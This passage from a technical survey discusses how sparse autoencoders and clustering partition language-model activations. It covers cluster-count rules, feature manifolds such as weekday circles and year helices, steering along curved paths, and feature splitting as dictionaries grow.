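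Venhoff and colleagues trained the ORZ-7B SAE five times from different random seeds and paired up the latents between runs. On average, 93 per cent of latents found a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. This is strong evidence that the categories are stable only if different latents in the same SAE point in clearly different directions. The abandoned geometric measure indicated that they are nearly parallel, in which case a latent could pass the 0.7 mark with the wrong partner.

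#### What steering adds

The most impressive results come from using the categories to steer a model. Each thinking model had a base model, the version from before it learned to reason at length. For every category, Venhoff and colleagues trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of step. They then gave the base model maths problems. Wherever the two models predicted different next words or word fragments, the researchers used the SAE to pick a category from the thinking model's activation and added that category's vector to the base model's activation.

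For thinking models trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), the intervention closed about 76 per cent of the accuracy gap between the base and thinking models. On a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of ORZ-32B's base model rose from 69.5 to 95.5 per cent, compared with 97.2 per cent for the thinking model. The intervention affected only 5 to 12 per cent of the words. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the reasoning steps and that reinforcement learning mostly taught them when to use each one.

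The controls show that the choice of category matters. In the two models tested, the full method closed about 77 per cent of the gap, while picking categories at random closed only 20 to 28 per cent. Replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the base model worse than it was on its own.

None of this shows that the number of categories is a property of the model. Suppose reasoning steps varied continuously, and an analyst divided the range into seven parts and trained a vector for each. The vector for the right part would still help more than a vector for a random part, as it would with twelve parts. The controls compare right categories with wrong ones at a fixed number of categories. Testing the number would require repeating the experiment at several dictionary sizes and checking whether performance peaks at one of them.

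In other models too, the quality of the categories didn't determine how useful they were. Four of the thinking models had learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning. Their categories scored about as well as the others, yet steering closed only 11 per cent of the gap. How well steering works evidently depends on what the base model can already do, which the category scores don't measure.

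### What the usual rules do when there are no clusters

Statisticians have several rules for choosing the number of clusters, k. Each is based on a property that real clusters produce but that data without clusters can also produce. For example, points spread evenly along a line have no clusters, yet k-means cuts the line into k equal pieces, which together explain 1 − 1/k² of the variance.

The elbow rule uses this figure. A second rule, the silhouette, compares two distances for each point: a, the average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and b, the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

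s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other, and a score of 0 means it lies on a boundary. The analyst picks the k with the highest average score. The table compares the even line with four tight, equally spaced bunches on the same line.

| k | Variance explained, even line | Silhouette, even line | Silhouette, four bunches |
|---|---|---|---|
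| 2 | 75% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.59 | about 0.8 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.57 | about 1 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.56 | about 0.9 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.54 | about 0.6 |

The silhouette score is highest at four clusters for the four bunches, but at two for the even line. It can't select a single cluster, because b is undefined without a second one. The even line's score of 0.63 also satisfies a common rule of thumb that scores above 0.5 indicate reasonable structure.

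The elbow rule also finds an elbow on the even line. The unexplained variance falls steeply, then levels off somewhere between k = 2 and k = 4. But this curve looks the same at every scale. Plotting k from 10 to 50 instead of from 1 to 5 shows an identical bend between 20 and 40. Plotting it from 5 to 50 shows a bend between about 10 and 20, which is where Venhoff and colleagues saw their elbow. Their scores don't measure variance, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, an elbow there doesn't require a natural number of reasoning steps.

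The gap statistic handles the even line correctly. It compares the clustering loss with the loss on random points spread evenly over the same range:

gap(k) = average log(loss on random points) − log(loss on the data)

The rule picks the smallest k after which the gap stops growing by more than chance. On the even line, the data are no easier to cluster than the random points, so the gap stays near zero and the rule returns k = 1. The rule works less well when the data lie on a curve, such as a circle in a plane. The random points fill the box around the curve, so their loss shrinks roughly as 1/k, while the loss on the curve shrinks as 1/k². The gap therefore keeps growing with k, but only because the data don't fill the box. Activations on a manifold in a space with hundreds of dimensions are an extreme case of this.

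#### A plateau in faithfulness

Besides applying the classical rules, an analyst of a neural network can choose the number of clusters, k, by testing how well the clusters predict what the network does. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (*Cluster Paths*, 2025) cluster the activations at several layers and describe each input by its list of cluster numbers, such as 2→5→1. They then train a separate classifier to predict the network's answer from this path alone, and call the classifier's success rate faithfulness. They choose the smallest k at which faithfulness levels off.

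One of their networks sorted photographs of celebrities into bald people and four hair colours. With a single cluster in the last layer, which adds no information, the paths predicted 78 per cent of the network's answers from the earlier layers alone. Five clusters in the last layer, one for each answer, raised this to 81 per cent, ten to 88 per cent and fifteen to about 90 per cent. Adding more clusters after that brought no improvement.

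Faithfulness can plateau at fifteen clusters even if the layer doesn't contain fifteen groups. Suppose a network's activations lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and it outputs "yes" above 0.4. If we divide the line into equal-width clusters and each predicts its majority answer, two clusters are right 90 per cent of the time and five are always right, because one of the boundaries falls at 0.4. If the network's threshold were 0.3, the first perfect score would come at ten clusters. Faithfulness measures how well the cluster boundaries line up with the network's decisions, which is useful for a short summary of its behaviour but provides little information about gaps between activations.

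Clusters sometimes match known groups. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained another network to tell cats from dogs, and usually put a red patch on the cats and a blue patch on the dogs. The network learned to rely on the patches, and its accuracy dropped from 96.5 to 54 per cent when the colours were randomised. They had expected two clusters in the last layer, but a third region kept appearing at different values of k, so they used three. Of the 10,000 images, 4,578 followed one path, and all but two of these had blue patches. Another 4,572 followed a second path, and all but five of these had red patches. A further 847 had a mixture of colours. The number three has an independent explanation here, because the researchers had used three kinds of patch: red, blue and everything else.

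Practical limits determined the number of clusters for a much larger image classifier. Using 20 clusters at each of three layers and 100 at the last kept the number of possible paths to 800,000, of which about 29,000 occurred.

### Clusters that come back, and clusters that don't

Another approach is to choose the k whose clusters change least from one run or sample to the next. But an idealised k-means is perfectly stable whenever there is a single best solution, and data spread evenly along a line has one for every k despite having no clusters. On such a line, the algorithm stops when every boundary lies halfway between two centres and every centre lies in the middle of its piece, which happens only when the pieces are equal in length. With enough data, even ordinary k-means will therefore return nearly the same k pieces from any starting point, whatever k is.

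Von Luxburg nevertheless thinks the most pessimistic reading of the theorem, that stability can never help, results from idealising the algorithm. Ordinary k-means tends to become unstable when k is too large. If the data form two well-separated bell-shaped groups and k is 3, it splits one group about half the time and the other group the rest of the time. When k is too small, small differences in the data determine whether the result is stable. Instability is therefore a useful warning about the choice of k, though a stable result is only weak evidence that the choice is right.

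Instability tends to rise with k even when the data have no clusters, because a larger k creates more boundaries for points to cross. An analyst who picks the most stable k will therefore lean towards small numbers. The usual correction is to divide by the instability of comparable data without clusters, though von Luxburg notes that nobody has properly compared the ways of doing this, and in von Luxburg's experience it often makes no difference. The theory also applies only when the clusters are roughly round and number around ten rather than a hundred, and von Luxburg calls the question of whether a dataset has 100 or 105 clusters "pretty useless".

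When a cluster boundary runs through a dense region, a small movement of either the boundary or the points relabels many points. Kroeger and Bindschaedler shifted their celebrity photographs by up to 5 per cent of the image size. The share of layers in which an image stayed in its cluster fell to 81 per cent, while accuracy fell only to 91 per cent of its original level. They take the cluster changes as an early sign that the network's internal representation is drifting. The changes could equally mean that the boundaries cut through dense regions, where even harmless movements would change the labels.

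Neuroscience offers a direct comparison between data with known types and data without them. In *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict how real neurons respond to images or films. The networks learned a list of numbers for each neuron, and the researchers clustered these lists. The lists describe biological neurons, so they aren't activations in the sense used for language models, but the statistical problem is the same. During training, an extra penalty pushed the lists into a chosen number of clusters. The researchers reasoned that if the neurons came in real types, this should make the types easier to find.

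The adjusted Rand index measures agreement between runs by comparing which pairs of neurons share a cluster in each run. It is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for chance agreement. Biologists already recognise distinct types of marmoset retinal cells. For these cells, the index was 0.96 across three seeds, and the clusters matched the known types almost perfectly.

One study tried from 5 to 60 clusters, in steps of five, for neurons in the mouse visual cortex, where the existence of distinct types is disputed. The penalty roughly doubled agreement between runs, but no number of clusters stood out. The study concluded that these neurons probably form a continuum, because distinct types would be expected to produce a clear peak at their true number.

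As Nellen and colleagues strengthened the penalty, maps of the neurons separated into more distinct clusters. Beyond a certain strength, however, the network predicted the neurons' responses less well and agreement between runs stopped improving. They suspect that the clusters came from erasing real differences between neurons, which would make the cleaner maps misleading.

A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to whether its interpretation will recur. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested common interpretation methods, including clustering, on many tabular datasets by resampling the data or adding noise. The interpretations were often unstable, and their stability was unrelated to the models' predictive accuracy. No method was the most stable on every dataset.

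### Why no rule works everywhere

Every rule so far fails on some kind of data, and there is a mathematical reason not to expect a perfect one. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg considered any procedure that takes the distances between a set of points and returns a grouping. Kleinberg asked it to meet three conditions:

- Changing the unit of distance, say from metres to feet, should not change the grouping.
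- Every possible grouping should be the answer for some set of distances.
- If points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart, the grouping should stay the same.

No procedure meets all three conditions, though each seems modest. By the second condition, some set of distances makes the procedure put every point in its own group. By the third, it must still do so if any of those distances grow, since they are all distances between groups. We can multiply any other set of distances by a number large enough that each exceeds its counterpart in the first set, and the procedure must then put every point in its own group again. By the first condition, multiplying the distances doesn't change the grouping, so the procedure must also group the points this way at their original distances. It therefore gives the same answer for all data, which contradicts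 the second condition.

A practical method has to give up at least one of the three. Fixing k gives up the second, because the method can then only return groupings with k groups. Merging points within a fixed distance of each other gives up the first, because the result depends on the unit of distance. Clusters can still exist under the theorem, and most reasonable methods will agree on four tight bunches. But every clustering method builds in some preference, and on data without clear gaps that preference can decide the answer.

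### K-means as a sparse dictionary with one active latent

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't entirely avoid this problem, although they describe an activation with many latents at once. Budd and colleagues show that if an SAE may use only one latent at a time, always at strength 1, its training loss becomes exactly the k-means loss. The number of clusters is then the dictionary size.

Allowing more latents to be active at once multiplies the number of regions an SAE can distinguish. An SAE with 4,096 latents can distinguish at most 4,096 regions when one latent is active at a time, and up to 8.4 million when two are active, because each pair of latents can define a region.

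Budd and colleagues also work out the most accurate way to describe data region by region. This method divides the data much as k-means does, then fits the main directions of variation separately within each region. It is more accurate than an SAE, but the same number in its description means something different in each region, whereas an SAE's latents keep their meaning everywhere. In a small test on 100 points in three clusters, the SAE's error fell between those of k-means and the region-by-region method, as the theory predicts.

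K-means is a natural baseline for SAEs because it shows how well plain clustering can reconstruct activations. On Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activations have 512 entries, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explains 72 to 87 per cent of the variance. Simpler SAEs for the same model explain a comparable share, although better ones often exceed 90 per cent. In GPT-2, k-means with 3,072 clusters explains about 87 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for an SAE with 32 active latents.

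These figures are not evidence that activations form thousands of clusters, because k-means can explain most of the variance even in data with no clusters. Cutting every side of a 12-dimensional cube in half makes 2¹², or 4,096, equal cells. If points fill the cube evenly, halving a side leaves a quarter of the variance along it, so the centres of the cells explain 75 per cent of the total, and k-means with 4,096 clusters can do at least as well. Yet no gaps separate the points into clusters, and shifting all the cuts slightly would hardly change the figure.

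If activations spread evenly in all 512 dimensions, splitting them in half along 12 of those dimensions would explain less than 2 per cent of the variance, and no arrangement of a few thousand clusters would do much better. Pythia's result therefore means its activations must be far more concentrated. They could form clusters or vary smoothly along a dozen or so main directions, and explained variance would be high in both cases. To distinguish the two, an analyst could generate smooth random data that matches the activations' variance in each direction, then run k-means on it. Only the amount by which the activations' score exceeds the smooth data's score would be evidence for clusters.

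## Weekdays, years and colours in sparse dictionaries

Quantities with a known order offer a better test of structure than explained variance. We know that 1987 comes between 1986 and 1988, and that orange lies between red and yellow. If a model's activations follow the same order along a curve, a dictionary of separate latents ought to preserve that order.

### Curves inside language models

In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), grouped latents that pointed in similar directions, and plotted the part of each activation that a group reconstructed. The days of the week formed a ring in Mistral 7B, and the years of the twentieth century formed a curve in GPT-2 small.

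Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the same activations in three dimensions and found that the rings weave up and down. To check the order of the years, they linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measured how far each year lay from 1900 along these links. The resulting order matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. They also found loops for colours and for dates in a different kind of model, which turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers. The colours followed the order of the colour wheel.

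Their theory separates whether a feature is present (such as "year") from what value it has (such as 1987). If each value has its own direction and nearby values have nearby directions, the feature's manifold has the same overall shape as the set of values. Years form a line, dates within a year form a loop, and a feature with seven separate values forms seven separate points. The weekday circle could therefore consist of seven tight clusters. In that case, seven labels would be natural units and would lose only the order of the days.

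Modell and colleagues also work out what distances on the manifold mean. Suppose the cosine similarity of two nearby directions v and v′ depends only on the distance δ between their values, as g(δ²) with g(0) = 1. For directions of length 1,

‖v − v′‖² = 2 − 2g(δ²) ≈ −2g′(0) · δ²

Each small step along the curve then has a length proportional to the change in value, with the same constant everywhere. These lengths add up, so the distance along the curve between two dates, for example, is proportional to the number of years between them. Straight-line distance is not, because it cuts across the bends.

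The bends may be useful to the model. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activation's entries. If the activation contains only a quantity z, those sums can only produce straight-line functions of z. If the curve also bends into a dimension that contains z², the sums can produce any quadratic function of z.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses such curves to decide where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model receives text as words and word fragments, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains. It adds up the lengths of these pieces, and the running count lies on a curved manifold. Attention heads then "twist" this manifold to estimate the distance to the end of the line.

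A circle shows how a twist could detect the approaching end of a line. If the character count is at angle θ on a unit circle and the line width is at angle φ, the dot product of the two points is cos(θ − φ), which is largest when the line is exactly full. Rotating one point by a fixed angle moves this maximum to a fixed number of characters before the end. Several attention heads with different rotations could together locate the end precisely.

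Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account by intervening on the model's activations, and they found "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the counting. These results make it hard to dismiss the curve as a by-product of plotting, since the model uses it to decide where to break the line. The SAE latents divide the curve into stretches. Gurnee and colleagues compare the latents to place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar latents in other models, each with activity that peaks around a particular position. A language model's labels for these latents often missed their role in counting.

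### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues treat an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds:

x = Σ_{i ∈ S} mᵢ,  mᵢ on manifold Mᵢ

The representation of a sentence about a cold Tuesday in 1987 might combine one point from each of the temperature, weekday and year manifolds. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to a sum of feature directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis.

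An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. The group should be no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which is two for a flat circle. The latents' strengths then serve as coordinates that vary smoothly along the curve. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal procedure for choosing latents would capture the manifold with k latents that span it, provided the reconstruction error is small and no two latents in the dictionary have a similarity above 1/(2k − 1). A trained SAE uses a simpler encoder, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will settle on that group.

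The alternative to capture is tiling, which Bhalla and colleagues divide into shattering and dilution. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold with little overlap, so one latent turns off as the next turns on along the curve. The height bands in the 3D-shape model may be an example. In dilution, several latents are active at every point, and the set of active latents changes gradually along the curve. Representing the whole curve then takes many more latents than it has dimensions, and no small group of them is enough. Reconstruction can be accurate in all these cases.

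To see which of them occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built data from known manifolds. They placed six versions each of eight types of shape (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments) at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each of two million training examples was the sum of points from four shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. This left plenty of room for capture, because the 48 shapes span about 126 dimensions in total and even two latents per dimension would have used only half of the dictionary.

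Small groups of latents reconstructed the shapes best when the SAE could use about four latents at a time. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with many more, several redundant latents were active at every point (dilution). The data and dictionary size stayed the same, so the sparsity setting caused the difference. The researchers knew that each example contained four shapes, but nobody knows the equivalent number for a language model, so an analyst can't use it to choose the sparsity.

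### Years, temperatures and weekdays in Llama

In their main test, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million words and word fragments. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and most allowed between 64 and 256 to be active. They analysed SAEs that explained roughly 85 per cent of the variance or more. To find the manifolds, they ran the model on sentences such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" and varied the number. They did the same for years, ages, colours, weekdays and several other quantities.

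For each manifold, they built a group of latents one at a time, always adding the latent that explained the most remaining variance. If the SAE had captured the manifold, the group would have needed only about as many latents as the manifold has dimensions. But explained variance kept rising well past that size before levelling off, which indicates dilution.

Some of this excess is unavoidable because latents can't have negative strengths, so covering both ends of one dimension usually takes two of them. The published curve is also an average over manifolds and SAE types, so it could hide a few cases of capture. But individual latents also behaved like tiles, each active on a limited part of a manifold.

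*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, describes two latents at opposite ends of the temperature curve. One is labelled "Cold weather and its effects", and the other "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Both labels are reasonable, but someone who found them far apart in a list of 32,768 entries would have no reason to think that they belong to one scale, or that the model also represents the mild days in between.

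The latents for years are stranger. Most of the SAEs learned latents for the last digit of the year, which are active once every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues describe the year manifold as a helix, and a simplified helix shows why these latents make sense. Suppose the helix makes one full turn per decade and rises steadily. A year with last digit d in decade D then has the position

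(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10), h·(D + d/10))

where h is the rise per decade. This is exactly the sum of two parts:

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10), h·d/10) + (0, 0, h·D)

The first part depends only on the last digit and the second only on the decade. Ten latents for the digits and one decade latent whose strength grows with D can therefore reconstruct 200 years exactly, using at most two latents at a time.

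Yet none of the eleven latents shows the curve. The latent for the digit 7 is active on 1967, 1977 and 1987, and an analyst would correctly name it "years ending in 7", but these inputs don't show that 1987 is next to 1988. That information is in the directions of the latents and how they combine, so an analyst who inspects latents individually will miss it, no matter how accurate the reconstruction is.

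### When a curve uses up the dictionary

Tiling may also prevent an SAE from finding other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. If feature i is present on a share pᵢ of inputs, and nᵢ latents serve it, the total loss is

Σᵢ pᵢ · Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

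An additional latent is best used where it lowers this sum the most. For a discrete feature, the first latent removes nearly all the avoidable loss, and a second adds nothing. If all features were discrete, a larger dictionary would therefore just find more of them, starting with the most common.

An SAE can keep using more latents to represent a manifold. Suppose a manifold is present on 10 per cent of inputs, and another latent would lower its loss on those inputs by 0.01. That would reduce the total loss by 0.001. Using the latent for a discrete feature that occurs on one input in 2,000 would reduce the total loss by at most 0.0005, so the SAE uses it for the manifold and misses the rare feature.

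It may seem odd that extra latents would help at all on a circle, since four can reconstruct it perfectly. The gain comes from the sparsity penalty, which in many SAEs is proportional to the sum of the latents' strengths. If n latents point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, and the two nearest reconstruct each point exactly, their strengths add up on average to

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

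This is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for twenty-four. More latents lower the penalty because each point lies closer to one of them. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs of these three sizes on a circle, the larger ones tiled it more finely and reached a slightly lower loss.

How badly this affects rare features depends on how fast feature frequency falls with rank and how fast the loss on a manifold falls as it gets more latents. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with a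 small β and all the others were discrete. A dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this situation. The frequencies of latents in published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 suggest an α between 0.5 and 0.7. Artificial spheres in six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05, which would be a problem if real features behaved the same way. But every point on those spheres was the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension.

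The likely reason is that a latent activates above a fixed threshold. On a thin shell, the right threshold limits activation to a small patch. Farther from the centre, the same threshold lets the latent activate across a much wider patch, so narrow tiles no longer work. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic, because the distance corresponds to how strongly a feature is present. Heavy tiling of a simple manifold would also produce latents with nearly identical neighbours, but they found few of these in the Gemma SAEs.

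Tiling dominated the dictionary in one small network. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, trained a network to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce eight other inputs, few of which were present at a time. The addition task produced a torus, a combination of two circles, which spanned four dimensions. In an SAE with 28 latents, 22 tiled the torus and only six remained for the eight other inputs. Two latents per dimension would have covered the torus and left 20 for the other inputs.

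The same study is also evidence against treating everything as a curve. Mackey and colleagues split the activations of three language models into a roughly straight part and a curved part, using the fact that a ray from the origin runs along the radius while a circle runs at right angles to it. Most of the information they could interpret was in the straight part, except in tasks with known curved geometry. However, they measured interpretability with a linear readout, which may favour straight structure.

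### Every design has a geometry

SAE types differ in which shapes they can isolate. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) summarises the experiments behind *Projecting Assumptions*. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. In a TopK SAE, only a fixed number of latents with the highest values stay active on each input. Each latent is therefore active in a wedge of directions, which suits concepts that differ in direction. Fixing the number also assumes that every input needs equally many latents, although a true-or-false property may need one and a complicated concept several.

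Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters. ReLU and JumpReLU latents did poorly on a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate. TopK reconstructed clusters badly when they had more dimensions than it had active latents. The researchers then designed SpaDE, an SAE that measures an activation's distance from a set of learned points and lets the number of active latents vary. SpaDE handled both kinds of cluster and tiled manifolds neatly in a small language model and a vision model.

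SpaDE, however, reconstructs an activation as a weighted average of learned points, which works well if the activation lies on a single manifold. Bhalla and colleagues prove that it fails to separate manifolds when the activation is a sum of points from different ones. Suppose the model adds a point for the weekday to a point for the year. Each learned point must then represent a combination, such as Tuesday in 1987. Covering seven weekdays and 200 years takes 207 latents if weekday and year latents can be added together, but 1,400 if each combination needs its own. On Llama, SpaDE explained only about 62 per cent of the variance.

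Bhalla and colleagues also compared how different SAEs divide the space around Llama's weekday manifold. They sampled points there and coloured each one by its most active latent. Every SAE design had latents that were selective for particular days, so the days come from the model. But the borders between days depended on the SAE's design. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, and SAEs with the standard penalty divided it with flat cuts.

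### Grouping latents that belong together

If a dictionary has tiled a manifold, an analyst may be able to recover the manifold by finding the right group of latents. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, but this fails in general. Latents that capture a manifold may be at right angles to each other, because they act as coordinate axes. Latents that tile a manifold may point in different directions if they cover distant parts of it, as the latents for cold and for extreme heat do.

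Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at which latents are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it is silent, and fitted a formula that physicists developed for magnets, the Ising model:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σ_{i<j} J_ij sᵢsⱼ )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after adjusting for all the other latents. This adjustment matters because two latents may be active together only because of a third. For example, latents for snow and skis might both be active whenever a latent for winter is. A raw count would link them, but J_ij would be near zero if the winter latent explained the whole connection.

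The sign of J also indicates how the SAE represents the manifold. J is mostly positive under capture, because the latents in a group are active together, and mostly negative under shattering, because each latent is active only where the others are inactive. Under dilution, the signs are mixed. The method therefore groups latents by the size of J, ignoring its sign, and then checks whether each group's activity varies in only a few main directions.

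The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising model separated the three groups clearly, as did a much simpler measure, how often one latent is active when the other is. Similarity of direction and the correlation between the latents' strengths did not separate them. This supports grouping latents by joint activity, but nine latents are a very small test, and the results give no reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure.

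On a full SAE for Llama, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a manifold nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call the approach "a workaround, not a solution". Some latents belong to several manifolds, which blurs the groups, and dilution, the condition they found in Llama, is the hardest to undo. In the synthetic data, groups were cleanest with 8 to 16 active latents and broke up when more were active.

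### Steering along the curve

If a model uses a curve, moving an activation along it should change the output in an orderly way. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer, then drew a smooth curve through the averages in calendar order. To steer from one day to another, they replaced the activation with 50 successive points along either the curve or a straight line.

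The usual method moves an activation in a straight line by adding a growing multiple of one direction. Monday and Thursday are three-sevenths of a turn apart on the circle of weekdays, so the midpoint of the line between them is about a fifth of the radius from the centre, where no weekday's activation lies. Moving along the curve shifted probability steadily from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, whereas moving along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any single day.

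Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities were from those the model produces without intervention and added up these distances over the whole path, so a lower total is better.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Part of this advantage comes from how the curve was built. It passes through the average activation for each day, in an order the researchers supplied, so steering along it was always likely to produce each day in turn. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers first chose a smooth path through the model's normal output probabilities, then searched for activations that would produce those outputs, without using the curve. The activation paths they found bent in much the same way as the curve. For weekdays, the match with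 the curve was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line.

The probability shifts steadily from one day to the next, which also suggests that the days have no sharp borders in the model. But few layers remain after layer 28 that could turn a gradual change into a sudden one, so an earlier layer would be a stronger test.

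A video model provides a clearer example, because position has no natural categories. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frame of a video of a car driving around a valley. Steering the network's activations along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering them in a straight line produced a blurred car that then jumped to its destination.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) found that its curved method helped most where the manifold was highly curved. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), straight-line steering pushed a model's number predictions far from the intended distribution, while steering along the manifold kept them much closer. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the manifold from activations without labels, so the analyst no longer has to supply the order.

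It is less clear how much curves matter for concepts without an obvious order. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, gave language models about 2,000 personas, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict, and used distances between activations to predict which of two personas behaves more like a third. On Llama, distance along the manifold gave the correct answer 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 62.1 per cent for straight-line distance and 50 per cent for guessing. Rescaling each direction by how much personas vary along it raised the straight-line result to 64.3 per cent, so about a third of the improvement didn't require a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues say that their method remains untested on abstract concepts such as refusal.

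### Dictionaries with multidimensional entries

Another response is to change the dictionary so that one entry can represent a whole manifold. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single latents with blocks of several directions. The only discrete step is selecting a few blocks for each activation. Within a selected block, the strength of each direction can take any value, positive or negative. The overall size of the block's contribution shows how strongly a concept is present, and its coordinates show where on the manifold the activation lies.

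This also makes the description shorter. Picking 8 blocks out of 10,000 takes about 91 bits. If each block has three directions, an ordinary SAE with the same number of directions would have to pick 24 latents out of 30,000, which takes about 278 bits. The strengths also take bits to describe, so larger blocks aren't always better.

On artificial data made by summing known manifolds, the best-matching block recovered 93 to 97 per cent of a manifold's variance on average, compared with about 53 per cent for an SAE. The comparison disadvantages the SAE because it allows only one latent per manifold, and a single direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle. The SAE as a whole may still have preserved the circle well. The test does show that one block can represent a whole manifold by itself, which one latent can't do.

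Fel and colleagues then applied the method to vision models. In DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. When they allowed up to 16 directions per block, the average block still used about three, which suggests that this number reflects the model and not just the limit on block size. The analyst still has to choose how many blocks the dictionary has and how many can be active. Reconstruction error can't be used to make either choice because it falls as either number increases. The directions within a block are also arbitrary, since rotating them together changes nothing, so Fel and colleagues plot the contributions of the whole block rather than individual directions.

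The clearest result concerns InceptionV1, an older image classifier with well-known neurons that detect curved lines. Each neuron responds to lines at a narrow range of angles. Each SAE latent also covers a narrow range, so the dictionary appeared to contain many separate curve detectors. A single block covered every angle and reconstructed the whole set as one closed loop. The block contains one component that goes around once as the line makes a full turn and another that goes around twice. Fel and colleagues conclude that some of the original neurons respond to the second component, which explains why they respond equally to a curved line and to the same line turned by 180 degrees.

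## How dictionary units split as the dictionary grows

Sparse dictionaries also divide properties that have no obvious underlying curve, and the number of pieces depends on how many latents the analyst allows. Researchers use the term feature splitting when several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trace the observation to 2023, when Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model. One of their examples was base64, which encodes files as strings of letters and digits so they can be sent as text. The SAE with 512 latents had one that responded to all base64. The SAE with 4,096 had three: one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that decoded to ordinary text.

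The line between letters and digits has a basis in the model, which processes neighbouring digits as a single token. One digit token therefore never follows another, so the two latents lead to different predictions. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that one "San Francisco" latent in a dictionary of one million split into two at four million and eleven at 34 million. The larger dictionaries also had latents for subjects that the smallest had missed, such as earthquakes.

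This splitting has two possible explanations. The model's own features may be very specific, and a small dictionary summarises them because it has too few latents to represent each one. Bricken and colleagues leaned towards this view, which implies that a larger dictionary is always closer to the model's features. Alternatively, the narrow latents may be compounds that the sparsity penalty encourages, like the nine coloured shapes that can replace three colours and three shapes. In that case, a larger dictionary can move further from the model's features.

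### Stitching two dictionaries together

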